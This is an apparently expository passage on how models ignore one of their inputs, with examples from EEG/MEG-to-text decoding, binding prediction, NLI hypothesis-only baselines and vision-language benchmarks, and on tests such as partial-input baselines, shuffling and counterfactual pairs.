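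A reward model can score low on the benchmark without ignoring the prompt. One small language model that graded each response separately got only 44% of pairs right, which is worse than it would have done by ignoring the prompt. Ties probably explain this, because Zhou and Li count equal scores as errors. A model may also use the prompt but misjudge which style it calls for. The benchmark covers only some of the ways prompts matter, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the responses differ in style rather than correctness. Zhou and Li didn't test whether reward models with higher scores produce better chatbots.

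Jin and colleagues built similar variation into their training data. They used 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and another 69,000 in which GPT-4o had written a criterion that favoured one of the two responses. Because the criterion can favour either response, general quality doesn't reliably predict which one is preferred. If criteria favour each response equally often and nothing in the responses indicates which, the written criterion provides one full bit of information about the preferred response. Jin and colleagues report that training on these pairs was crucial for getting the model to adjust its scores to users' stated preferences.

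## Why can brain-decoding and molecular-binding models do without one of their two inputs?

Jin and colleagues could have GPT-4o write as many criteria as they needed. Scientific measurements are more expensive, so researchers often reuse one part of each pair. For example, several volunteers read the same sentences, a laboratory measures the same stretch of DNA in many kinds of cell, or a drug company tests one molecule on many proteins. A model can then learn about the repeated part and neglect the other input.

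### Text from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. An EEG-to-text model receives the EEG recorded while somebody reads a sentence and is trained to output that sentence. The recording is the covariate, the next word is the target, and the words before it are the remaining input.

Much of this research uses the ZuCo dataset. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, reports 12 readers and 1,107 sentences in the first part and 18 readers and 739 sentences in the second. The same sentence can therefore be paired with a dozen or more recordings, which is fixed-target pairing even though every pair is genuine.

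The earlier words make the recording nearly redundant. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 equally common training sentences. Picking one of them takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the recording can reduce the loss on a whole sentence by at most 10 bits. For a sentence of 21 words, that is about half a bit per word. Most of the gain comes at the first few words, because after those only one memorised sentence still fits. A model that uses the recording this way is identifying a memorised sentence, and testing it on unseen sentences reveals this.

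*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the field's best-known warning. They trained three pretrained language models on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. They ran every test twice, once with the model continuing from its own output and once with the correct earlier words supplied (teacher forcing). The table shows results for two of the models. BLEU-1 scores are roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

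| Trained on | Tested on | BART, own words | BART, correct words supplied | T5, own words | T5, correct words supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 | 16.6 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 | 16.0 | 43.5 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 43.6 |

Supplying the correct words nearly tripled the scores, but real recordings gave no advantage. Without those words, the models often began their output with "He was" regardless of the sentence. For one film review, the BART model trained and tested on EEG produced a sentence about someone's election to the US House of Representatives. T5 may have picked up something from the EEG, since its score fell by about a point when noise replaced it at test time. But a T5 model that had never received EEG scored only about a point lower.

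Jo and colleagues put all recordings of a given sentence in the same set, either training or test. Assigning recordings at random would leak test sentences into training, as with slices of patients' records. With 12 readers per sentence and 80% of recordings in training, the chance that a test sentence's other 11 recordings all stay out of the training set is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* that every existing method of splitting such data across readers leaked test material into training.

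### Do the newest systems beat noise?

Several groups have since tried to build systems or datasets that pass this test. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark, COFETT, and compared eight models on it and on ZuCo. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduced SemKey, which predicts a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from EEG and passes them to a language model. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (Collautti, Mao et al., 2026) uses the recording to find similar training sentences, which a language model merges into one. The newest system, from *EEGHyena2* (Zhou and Liu, 2026), ranks possible words from the EEG, and a language model chooses among them.

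| System and data | Measure | Real EEG | Control | What the control was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGPT, ZuCo | Match to the sentence's meaning (correlation × 100) | 7.04 | 6.51 | Noise in training and testing |
| EEGPT, COFETT | The same | 17.13 | 6.51 | Noise |
| SemKey, ZuCo | Finds the right sentence among 24 | 16.24% | 4.17% | Noise in testing only |
| SemKey, ZuCo | Content words recovered | 2.71% | 0.04% | Noise in testing only |
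| Sentence retrieval, ZuCo | Similarity of meaning | 0.181 | 0.139 | EEG shuffled in time |
| EEGHyena2, ZuCo | BLEU-1 | 21.4 | 20.8 | Language model without EEG |
| EEGHyena2, ROAMM | Overlap in word order (ROUGE-L) | 10.47 | 7.89 | EEG evidence replaced by its training average |

Real EEG gives the best result in every row, but Zhang, Bao and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference for any model on ZuCo. The larger gaps need careful interpretation.

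For COFETT, two people read sentences and then silently recalled them, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times over eight days. The training and test recordings came from different sessions but used the same sentences, so a model could succeed by recognising a familiar sentence. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, EEGPT's score fell from 17.13 to 6.96. The noise scores for all eight models match those for ZuCo to two decimal places, even though one dataset is in Chinese and the other in English, so the noise test may not have been run separately on COFETT.

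SemKey faces a harder test, because none of its test sentences appears in training. But when it receives noise, it outputs gibberish such as "W. W. W.", which would score close to zero in any case. Wang and colleagues also report a better baseline, an older model that produces the same sentence for every recording and recovers 2.04% of content words. SemKey's advantage over that model is about 0.7 percentage points.

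Finding the right sentence among 24 is stronger evidence, since a constant answer can't beat chance, but it still requires little information. Suppose a system knew two independent yes-or-no facts about the sentence, each true of half the candidates, and otherwise guessed. On average it would be right about 17% of the time, slightly more often than SemKey. Topic and sentiment are facts of roughly this kind. SemKey also receives the reader's identity and the name of the dataset, which may reveal part of the topic without any brain activity.

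Collautti and colleagues held out their test sentences too, and found a significant advantage in four of nine readers. However, they assigned the shuffled recordings to sentences at random, which also broke the link between reading time and sentence length. Reading time alone could explain some of the difference.

Zhou and Liu give EEGHyena2 the first word and estimate the sentence's length from the number of words the reader looked at. Their control, Llama-2, gets the same first word and length estimate but no EEG. It recovers slightly more of the content words after the first word than EEGHyena2 does, though every method they tested recovers less than 3% of them. The ROAMM result does show that the recording influences the output. Zhou and Liu suggest that EEG mainly reveals who is reading and which task they are doing, and one task in ZuCo consists entirely of film reviews. For a sentence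 about *Men in Black II*, the system's top guesses included "unwatchable" and "shapeless", while the correct words ranked between 30th and 7,301st.

The newest systems therefore outperform noise baselines on some measures, but much of this advantage may come from identifying the kind of text a person is reading, and none of them can yet decode the words.

### When the recording's timing reveals the words

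A model can also rely on the length of a brain recording instead of the brain activity in it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, tested how well a model could predict the next word piece from magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people listening to stories. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and usually gives a clearer signal than EEG. The model was right 90.6% of the time with real recordings, but also 66.3% of the time with random noise of the same length, because the length revealed which sentence was playing. When all inputs had the same length, accuracy fell to 5.1% with MEG and 1.5% with noise.

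In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found a subtler clue in the duration of each word. An influential method cuts a three-second window at the start of each word and decodes all the windows in a sentence together. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a network can match the shared parts to work out how long each word lasts, which helps it identify short words such as "the". The method identified 22.3% of words from real MEG and 22.0% from synthetic signals with the same overlaps, while guessing among the 50 candidate words would give 2%. When the researchers decoded each window separately, accuracy on real MEG fell to 9.5%, which is a better measure of what the network learns from the brain.

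Some information survives such controls. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used windows of fixed length and put all recordings of the same audio in the same data split, regardless of who had listened to it. Using MEG, their model picked the matching three-second clip out of 1,464 candidates 44% of the time. On an EEG dataset, the same approach performed close to chance.

### Average activity across cell types

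Almost all the cells in a body contain the same DNA, but they use different parts of it. Biologists measure this activity at each position in the DNA, for example as how much each gene is expressed, and train models to predict it in unmeasured cell types. One input is the DNA sequence around the position. The other, the covariate, is information about the cell type, often other measurements from the same cells. Each position appears in the training set once for every cell type, and its activity is often similar in most of them.

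In *A pitfall for machine learning methods aiming to predict across cell types*, Schreiber, Singh and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can appear accurate by memorising each position's average activity. They found this in models of gene expression and in models of the boundaries between regions of folded DNA.

A model can score well by predicting only the average activity at each position. Suppose this average varies between positions with a variance of 9, and the activity at each position varies between cell types with a variance of 1. The model then explains 90% of the total variance, and its predictions for a new cell type have a correlation of about 0.95 with the measurements. But it makes the same predictions for liver and brain, so it explains none of the differences between them, which are usually the reason for building such a model.

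Here too, the DNA sequence identifies the position and therefore its stored average. But the same position occurs with different targets, and only the cell type can explain the remaining variance of 1. Using the covariate therefore still reduces the training error, though much less than learning the averages does.

Testing on an unseen cell type doesn't expose the problem, because the model has already seen the same positions in training. Schreiber and colleagues recommend comparing every model with the average and holding out positions as well as cell types. Even then, a model might infer a new position's typical activity from its sequence, so a more direct test is whether it correctly predicts which cell types are more active than others at a single position.

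### Molecules with a record of binding

A binding model receives a molecule and a protein and predicts whether they will attach to each other, which helps chemists choose candidate drugs to test. Let the protein be the covariate. It can't remove more uncertainty than the molecule leaves:

I(Y; C | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

If a molecule binds 18 of the 20 proteins listed with it, only about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether it binds a given protein on that list. A model that always answers "binds" for that molecule is right 90% of the time without using the protein input. The same can happen with a protein that binds most of the molecules listed with it.

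*Improving the generalizability of protein–ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind* (Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues, 2023) reports this in leading deep-learning models. (A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein.) A simple method that used no chemical information, only the number of recorded partners each molecule and protein had, did about as well as one of these models on new pairs of molecules and proteins that were already in the training data.

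How much a model can use this shortcut depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. If the test pairs are new but both partners appeared in training, the model can use the records of both. If only the molecule is unseen, the model can still use the protein's record. Both records are unavailable only when both partners are unseen, and Chatterjee and colleagues found that existing models generalised poorly in such tests.

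Even that split can miss a shortcut that comes from how researchers chose the molecules. The DUD-E dataset covers 102 proteins and provides about 50 decoys for each known binder. Decoys are molecules that researchers assume don't bind, usually without testing them. The designers matched decoys to binders in properties such as weight but gave them different structures to make binding less likely, so a molecule's structure became a clue to its label.

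In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance of deep learning in structure-based virtual screening*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on the molecules alone. It separated binders from decoys about as well as a network that also received the protein. Unlike a lookup table of known molecules, the rule it learned keeps working on new molecules as long as the same procedure produces the decoys. Training without the protein reveals that a model can ignore it, and so would testing on molecules that bind some proteins but failed to bind others in the laboratory.

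### How generated negatives create a shortcut

Databases mostly record pairs that bind, so researchers often have to generate the *negatives*, pairs that don't. Suppose a database covers ten proteins and six molecules. Molecule A, which chemists have studied heavily, binds five of the proteins. Molecules B to F each have one known partner. That gives ten binding pairs, and a programmer wants ten negatives. The table shows the average result for each of three methods of generating them.

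| Source of the negatives | A: binds / doesn't | B to F: binds / doesn't | New molecules: binds / doesn't | Accuracy without the protein | Most the protein can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs not in the database | 5 / 1 | 5 / 9 | none | 70% | 0.85 bits |
| As many negatives as binders for each molecule | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | none | 50% | 1 bit |
| Ten molecules from another collection | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 100% | 0 bits |

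Of the 60 possible pairs, 50 aren't in the database, and only five of those involve A. A random draw of ten of these therefore includes A once on average. The rule "A binds and nothing else does" is then right for 14 of the 20 pairs, so the number of known partners becomes an unintended clue. Giving each molecule equal numbers of binders and negatives removes this shortcut, but the proteins may need balancing too. The third method is the worst, because a model only has to recognise which collection a molecule came from. With any of these methods, some negatives may actually bind, since a pair may be missing from the database only because nobody has tested it.

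Immunologists face the same choice. A T cell's receptor recognises particular protein fragments, called epitopes. Databases mainly list receptors with epitopes they do recognise, so researchers create negatives themselves. Some re-pair the receptors and epitopes in the database, while others take receptors from the blood of healthy people. In *The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge*, Dens, Laukens and colleagues (2023) showed that the second method can make a model look much better than it is, because the model can learn to tell the two sources of receptors apart and ignore the epitope.

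Here the epitope is the covariate, and it also recurs, because a few well-studied epitopes account for a large share of the known pairs. Predicting binding is therefore fairly easy for an unseen receptor but hard for an unseen epitope. *Benchmarking of T cell receptor–epitope predictors with ePytope-TCR* (Drost and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 published predictors. The newer ones worked for epitopes with many known receptors, but every predictor failed for less common epitopes. Scores also differed systematically between epitopes, so a high score might reflect the epitope more than the pair.

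Recurring partners can mislead a model even when no one has to generate negatives. PDBbind is a collection of protein–molecule structures with measured binding strengths. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025), Graber, Stockinger and colleagues removed PDBbind training structures that closely resembled those in the standard tests. Leading models scored substantially lower when retrained on the remaining data. The researchers' own model kept most of its accuracy, and its predictions became poor when they removed the protein from its input.

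## How can one tell whether a model uses an input?

Graber and colleagues' trained model predicts poorly without the protein, which shows that it responds to that input. But another model might predict as well from the molecules alone as this one does with the protein, and this one may respond wrongly to many proteins. These two possibilities need separate tests.

| Question | Test | Result to calculate |
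|---|---|---|
| Do the data require the covariate? | Partial-input baseline | Loss of a model trained without C, minus loss of a model trained with C |
| Does the trained model respond to it? | Shuffle or noise test | Loss of the trained model on shuffled or random C, minus its loss on the true C |
| Is the response correct? | Controlled swap | Share of cases the model gets right both before and after a change of C that changes the correct answer |

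### Training without the premise

In *natural language inference*, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this.

For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses only. It labelled 67.0% correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. The classifier could do this because workers often wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" (which contradicts almost any activity), and entailments with general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The example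 in the workers' instructions contained both "animal" and "outdoors".

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypothesis alone for ten datasets. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Most common label |
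|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers, for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers, for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program, from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | A program, from the premises or general knowledge | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On SPR, the classifier without premises even beat the best published result for models with them, 80.6%.

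Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. A leading model of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues, but this inference is too strong. Their classifier scores 0% on the hard part by definition, so a model that scores 72.7% there must be getting something more from its input.

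A low score from a partial-input baseline can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model trained only on the hypotheses can then only guess, but a model trained on both sentences can score 100% while ignoring the hypothesis. A second baseline trained without the hypothesis would reveal this shortcut, but not the one in their other dataset, which splits a code for the label between the two sentences so that neither half alone reveals anything about the label.

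Real data contain milder versions. A BERT model reached 70.1% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added, and 88.3% with the whole premise. The noun "camera", for example, helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, since people in captions usually smile at cameras.

### How much information can a model extract?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that depends on what a model can extract. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a model that can't decrypt it gains nothing. They therefore fix a family of models, V, and define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach with X. In the notation used here, the *usable information* that C adds is

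I_V(C → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, C)

The family V must include models that ignore their input, so that an extra input never has negative value. If V contains every possible model, the result is ordinary conditional mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) estimates the version with two inputs by training one model on both and another with a constant, such as zeros, in place of C.

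Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the idea to SNLI and extended it to single examples. If g is the model trained without an input and g′ the model trained with it, the input's value for one example is log₂ g′(y) − log₂ g(y), where y is the example's label. The value can be negative, for instance when the example is mislabeled.

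For BERT, the hypothesis alone provides about 0.57 bits on average, and the premise alone provides almost exactly 0. Both sentences together provide about 1.19 bits, so the premise adds about 0.62 bits for a model that already has the hypothesis. Testing each input by itself would have missed this contribution.

These estimates need care when the gain is small. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that overfitting lowered the estimates well before it lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. With 10,000 examples and log probabilities no lower than −5, the bound allows an error of about 0.24 nats at 90% confidence, before adding a term for the complexity of the family. The actual error is usually smaller, but the bound is too loose to confirm a gain of 0.01 bits.

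### Context in machine translation

To translate "it" into German, a model has to choose between *er*, *sie* and *es*, and the noun that decides this may be in the previous sentence. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, measure how much a model gains from previous sentences with *conditional cross-mutual information*:

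CXMI(C → Y | X) ≈ (1/N) Σ log [q(y | x, c) / q(y | x)]

Here x is the sentence to translate, y its correct translation, c the earlier sentences, and N the number of test sentences. The two probabilities can come from different models, but then part of the difference might come from how the models were trained. Fernandes and colleagues use one model for both, and train it with varying amounts of context so that its training includes sentences without any.

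Adding one previous sentence helped most, and adding more made little further difference. Earlier sentences of the translation helped more than earlier sentences of the original, from which a pretrained model gained almost nothing. On a test of German pronouns, a sentence's CXMI correlated at about 0.37 with whether the model needed the context to pick the right pronoun. The correlation is modest, as one would expect if context also helps in ways unrelated to pronouns. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends CXMI to individual sentences and words, so that researchers can look for these other uses of context.

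### Shuffling the covariate

A shuffle test needs no extra training, because it compares two losses of the finished model:

Δ = loss(x, shuffled c) − loss(x, true c)

Sahasrabudhe repeated this throughout training to find out when the network began to use the selector.

Δ is not the amount of information in the covariate. Suppose C is a tip about a fair coin toss that is right 90% of the time, and a model gives the side named in the tip a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.47 bits with the true tips and 1.74 bits with shuffled ones, so Δ is 1.27 bits, although the tip is worth only 0.53. The model loses more by trusting a wrong tip than it would by having none. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, and the tester shuffles C only among examples with the same x, then

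Δ = I(Y; C | X) + E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, c′))]

where c′ is the shuffled covariate. The second term is the cost of trusting c′.

Δ can also be zero for a model that responds strongly. If the tips are worthless but the model trusts them anyway, it loses 1.74 bits per toss whether or not somebody shuffles them. To detect any response, right or wrong, the tester has to compare the outputs themselves. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define such a measure for a model that answers a question q about an image v:

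G = E[KL(p(· | q, v) ‖ p(· | q, v′))]

where v′ is another image that could have accompanied the question. G is zero only if the image never changes the probabilities of the answers.

Shuffling can create impossible combinations. If the covariate is the number of years since an operation and the history includes the patient's age, some ten-year-olds will appear to have had surgery 30 years ago. A large Δ may then show only that the model behaves strangely on impossible inputs. Shuffling among patients of similar age avoids this. But if the history determines the covariate completely, shuffling among patients with the same history changes nothing, because the dataset contains no patients with the same history and different covariate values.

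Replacing the covariate with noise only after training raises the same difficulty, because the model has never received noise before. Training a second model on noise avoids the problem and provides a partial-input baseline of the same size and design. The EEG researchers did both, so they could separate the effect of unfamiliar input from how much the recordings helped the model.

### Swaps with known answers

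Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replace the premise with one from another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so they count how often the model's answer changes when its original answer was not neutral.

Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, which fits the strong hypothesis-only baseline for that dataset. But in reading comprehension, models changed their answers over 95% of the time even though partial inputs beat the simplest baseline by 32 to 71 points. A strong partial-input baseline therefore doesn't show how a model with the full input behaves. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this either, because as the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose while the share of changed answers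 fell from 93% to 62%.

Random swaps are a valid test only if the expected answer is right. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand. Every MultiNLI pair was neutral, but only 70% of the SNLI pairs were, so they left SNLI out. Many SNLI captions describe "a man" or "a woman", so two unrelated sentences may seem to contradict each other. A model can also pass the test for a poor reason, such as answering "neutral" whenever the sentences share few words.

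Writing the swaps by hand solves both problems but makes the test smaller. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited 600 examples that simple or partial-input models had got right. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original caption contradicts this, since she is walking an ox through a green field. In the edited caption, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

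A model that ignores the premise (the caption) gives the same answer before and after the premise is edited, so it can't be right on both versions. A standard model with the full input got between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model had learned to use the premise, though not reliably, from a dataset that rarely required it to.

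*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the opposite edit to test language models that judge where another AI system's run went wrong. It moves a misleading cue within the record of the run and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

### Do vision-language models need the image?

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described pictures that didn't exist.

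The ratio of a model's score without an input to its score with that input includes lucky guesses. On a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. After subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing from both scores, the ratio is 52%.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a partial-input baseline for a chest X-ray benchmark, using a language model with 3 billion weights that could not process images. On held-out questions it beat every leading model they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on more than 570,000 questions from the same source. But the result shows that a model can work out many answers from the wording of the questions and options.

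The wording of the test also affects the result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers who use such a prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image will miss some.

They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This filter is too severe to measure how well a model uses images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the filter removes many questions that do need the image. All three models answered the remaining questions wrong without the image, which probably explains the score below chance.

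Averages over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between domains. Ahmed and colleagues collected questions from ten domains, including documents and medical scans. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, but adding the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

Some newer benchmarks are better at showing whether a model uses an input. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) also tests models with the image but no question, because a model may be able to pick the right answer from the options alone.

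Passing the image-free test doesn't show that a model looks at the right part of the picture. The POPE benchmark asks whether a particular object is present. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that open models fell to about chance on it without an image, so the image mattered. They then used an image editor to replace the object in question with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then always "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Apparently the rest of the scene can lead a model to answer "yes", as a kitchen might when the question is about a kettle.

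Ahmed and colleagues replaced the whole image instead. Given a blank image or one unrelated to the question, the models they tested answered as if they had the right image 45% to 88% of the time. Such answers can be hard to judge. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases when the wrong image came from the same domain, and on 13 of 140 when the image was blank.

### Inputs that stand in for each other

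Lan and colleagues also blacked out the object and left the rest of the image intact. Most models still usually said the object was there. Covering a rectangle around the object, which also hid some of its surroundings, reduced the "yes" answers much further.

The same thing happens whenever two inputs carry the same information. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let C₁ and C₂ both equal Y, and let a model give +1 the probability σ(5C₁ + 5C₂). Setting either input to 0 raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits, but setting both to 0 raises it by 1 bit. Retraining without one of them would not raise the loss either. A tester who removes inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the hospital, removing only the number of days until the next visit or only the date of that visit could have little effect for the same reason, so the tester should remove them together.

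Looking inside a model doesn't settle whether it uses an input, because a linear probe may recover the input from the model's activations even if later layers discard it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small language models to tell positive from negative text. In 99% of the training examples, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" revealed the label.

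Probes could easily read the prefix from the activations, yet one of the models, Gemma, classified 84.2% of texts correctly without it. When capital letters revealed the label instead, Gemma's accuracy without that cue was 60.2%. Singh concludes that a cue matters only if the model represents it in a similar direction to the label. The evidence for this is mixed, because the other model, Llama, did 30 points worse without the prefix even though its directions for the prefix and the label were almost unrelated.

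### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor tests a hospital model only on patients who weren't in the training data. The model is given a patient's history and the number of days until a future visit, and it forecasts the risk that the patient will be in poor condition at that visit. The four scores in this table are invented.

| Test | Invented score | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
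| Train the same design without the days | Loss rises by 0.04 bits | The days carry a little information that this kind of model can use |
| Shuffle the days among patients with similar histories | Loss rises by 0.10 bits | The trained model responds to the days, and the true days lead to better forecasts than shuffled ones |
| Recover the days from the activations with a linear probe | The probe explains 98% of their variation | The number is present inside the network, which says nothing about the forecast |
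| Forecast two later visits from one history | The visit with the poorer condition gets the higher risk in 54% of 400 pairs | The model may be no better than chance at telling which visit will be worse |

For the last test, the auditor chooses patients whose condition changed between the two visits, half for the worse and half for the better. A model that ignored the days would give both visits the same risk and score 0%. A model that raised everybody's risk as time passed would score 50%. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 49% to 59%, so the auditor can't rule out that the model has learned only this general trend.

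That would be compatible with both the gains in the first two rows and a model that treats an early return as a sign of illness. The hospital could reasonably use the number of days when forecasting for groups of patients who return at the usual intervals. But it has no good evidence that the model can predict how one patient's condition in 730 days will differ from their condition in 2 days.

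## Which changes to pairs or training objectives make a model use the input?

The last test in the audit gave the model the same history twice, with a different number of days and a different outcome each time. Training pairs of the same form reward a model for using the number of days. The design rule is to change the covariate, hold the rest of the input fixed, and let the correct target change with the covariate.

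Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs, each with the question "Is the umbrella open?" The photograph is the covariate, and the question is the remaining input.

| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella open | 90 | 0 |
| Umbrella closed | 0 | 10 |

A model that ignores the photographs can always answer "yes" and be right 90% of the time. The gain from using the photographs would be 0.47 bits per question. Collecting 900 more photographs in the same way would raise the counts to 900 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers, but the gain would stay at 0.47 bits because conditional mutual information depends on proportions, not totals. If every umbrella were open, the gain would be zero no matter how many photographs the programmer collected.

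Suppose the programmer finds, for each original photograph, a similar one with the other answer. This adds 90 closed umbrellas and 10 open ones, making 100 of each. The photograph now adds 1 bit of information about the answer, and a model that ignores it gets only half of the answers right. The new answers have to be true, however. If the programmer crossed the pairs by keeping the old answer for each new photograph, the open and closed umbrellas would each have 90 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, and the photograph would add 0 bits.

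The rule also works for questions with many possible answers. If every photograph has a partner with a different answer to the same question, no single answer can be right more than half the time. If the photograph also determines the answer, it adds at least 1 bit of information about it.

### One question, two photographs

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) applied this rule to VQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs. The question writers could see the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one in the picture. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

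The answers had to vary for the same question. If all answers had only been equally common across the dataset, a model could still have guessed from the wording of each question. For each photograph, the researchers used an image network to find the 24 most similar ones in the collection. A crowd worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, contains about 1.1 million combinations of a question and a photograph.

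For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object was too small to affect which photographs counted as similar, or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the ten workers' most common answer was the same as the original answer.

The table compares MCB, the winner of a 2016 competition on the original dataset, with a model that received only the question. The last row is the difference between them.

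| | Trained and tested on VQA | Trained on VQA, tested on v2 | Trained on part of v2 (same size as VQA), tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 43.0% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| Difference | 12.2 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 |

MCB lost about 6 points on the balanced test, and the other two models the researchers tested lost about 7. The question-only model also lost nearly 7, so MCB's advantage over it hardly changed. The losses therefore mainly show that the old test rewarded guessing, though the researchers interpret them as proof that the models had learned to guess from the question. The growth in MCB's advantage from 12.8 to 14.6 points, with the same amount of data, is better evidence for balanced training. This advantage is only a rough measure of how much MCB used the photographs, because MCB and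 the question-only model differ in design.

The matched photographs also make it possible to test whether a model's answer changes when only the photograph does. Another model, trained on the original dataset, gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After balanced training, the model used the photographs more, giving the same answer in 49.4% of pairs, but it still got both right in only 17.7%.

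### Rewriting one sentence and keeping the other

People can make a pair by editing a text instead of searching for a second text that fits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) took about 1,700 training examples from SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses. Crowd workers kept each hypothesis and rewrote its premise twice, once to make each of the other two labels correct. For example, the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a premise about "an elderly woman in a crowd", but becomes neutral if the premise mentions only "an elderly person". Other workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis. Each revision took about four minutes and cost 65 cents.

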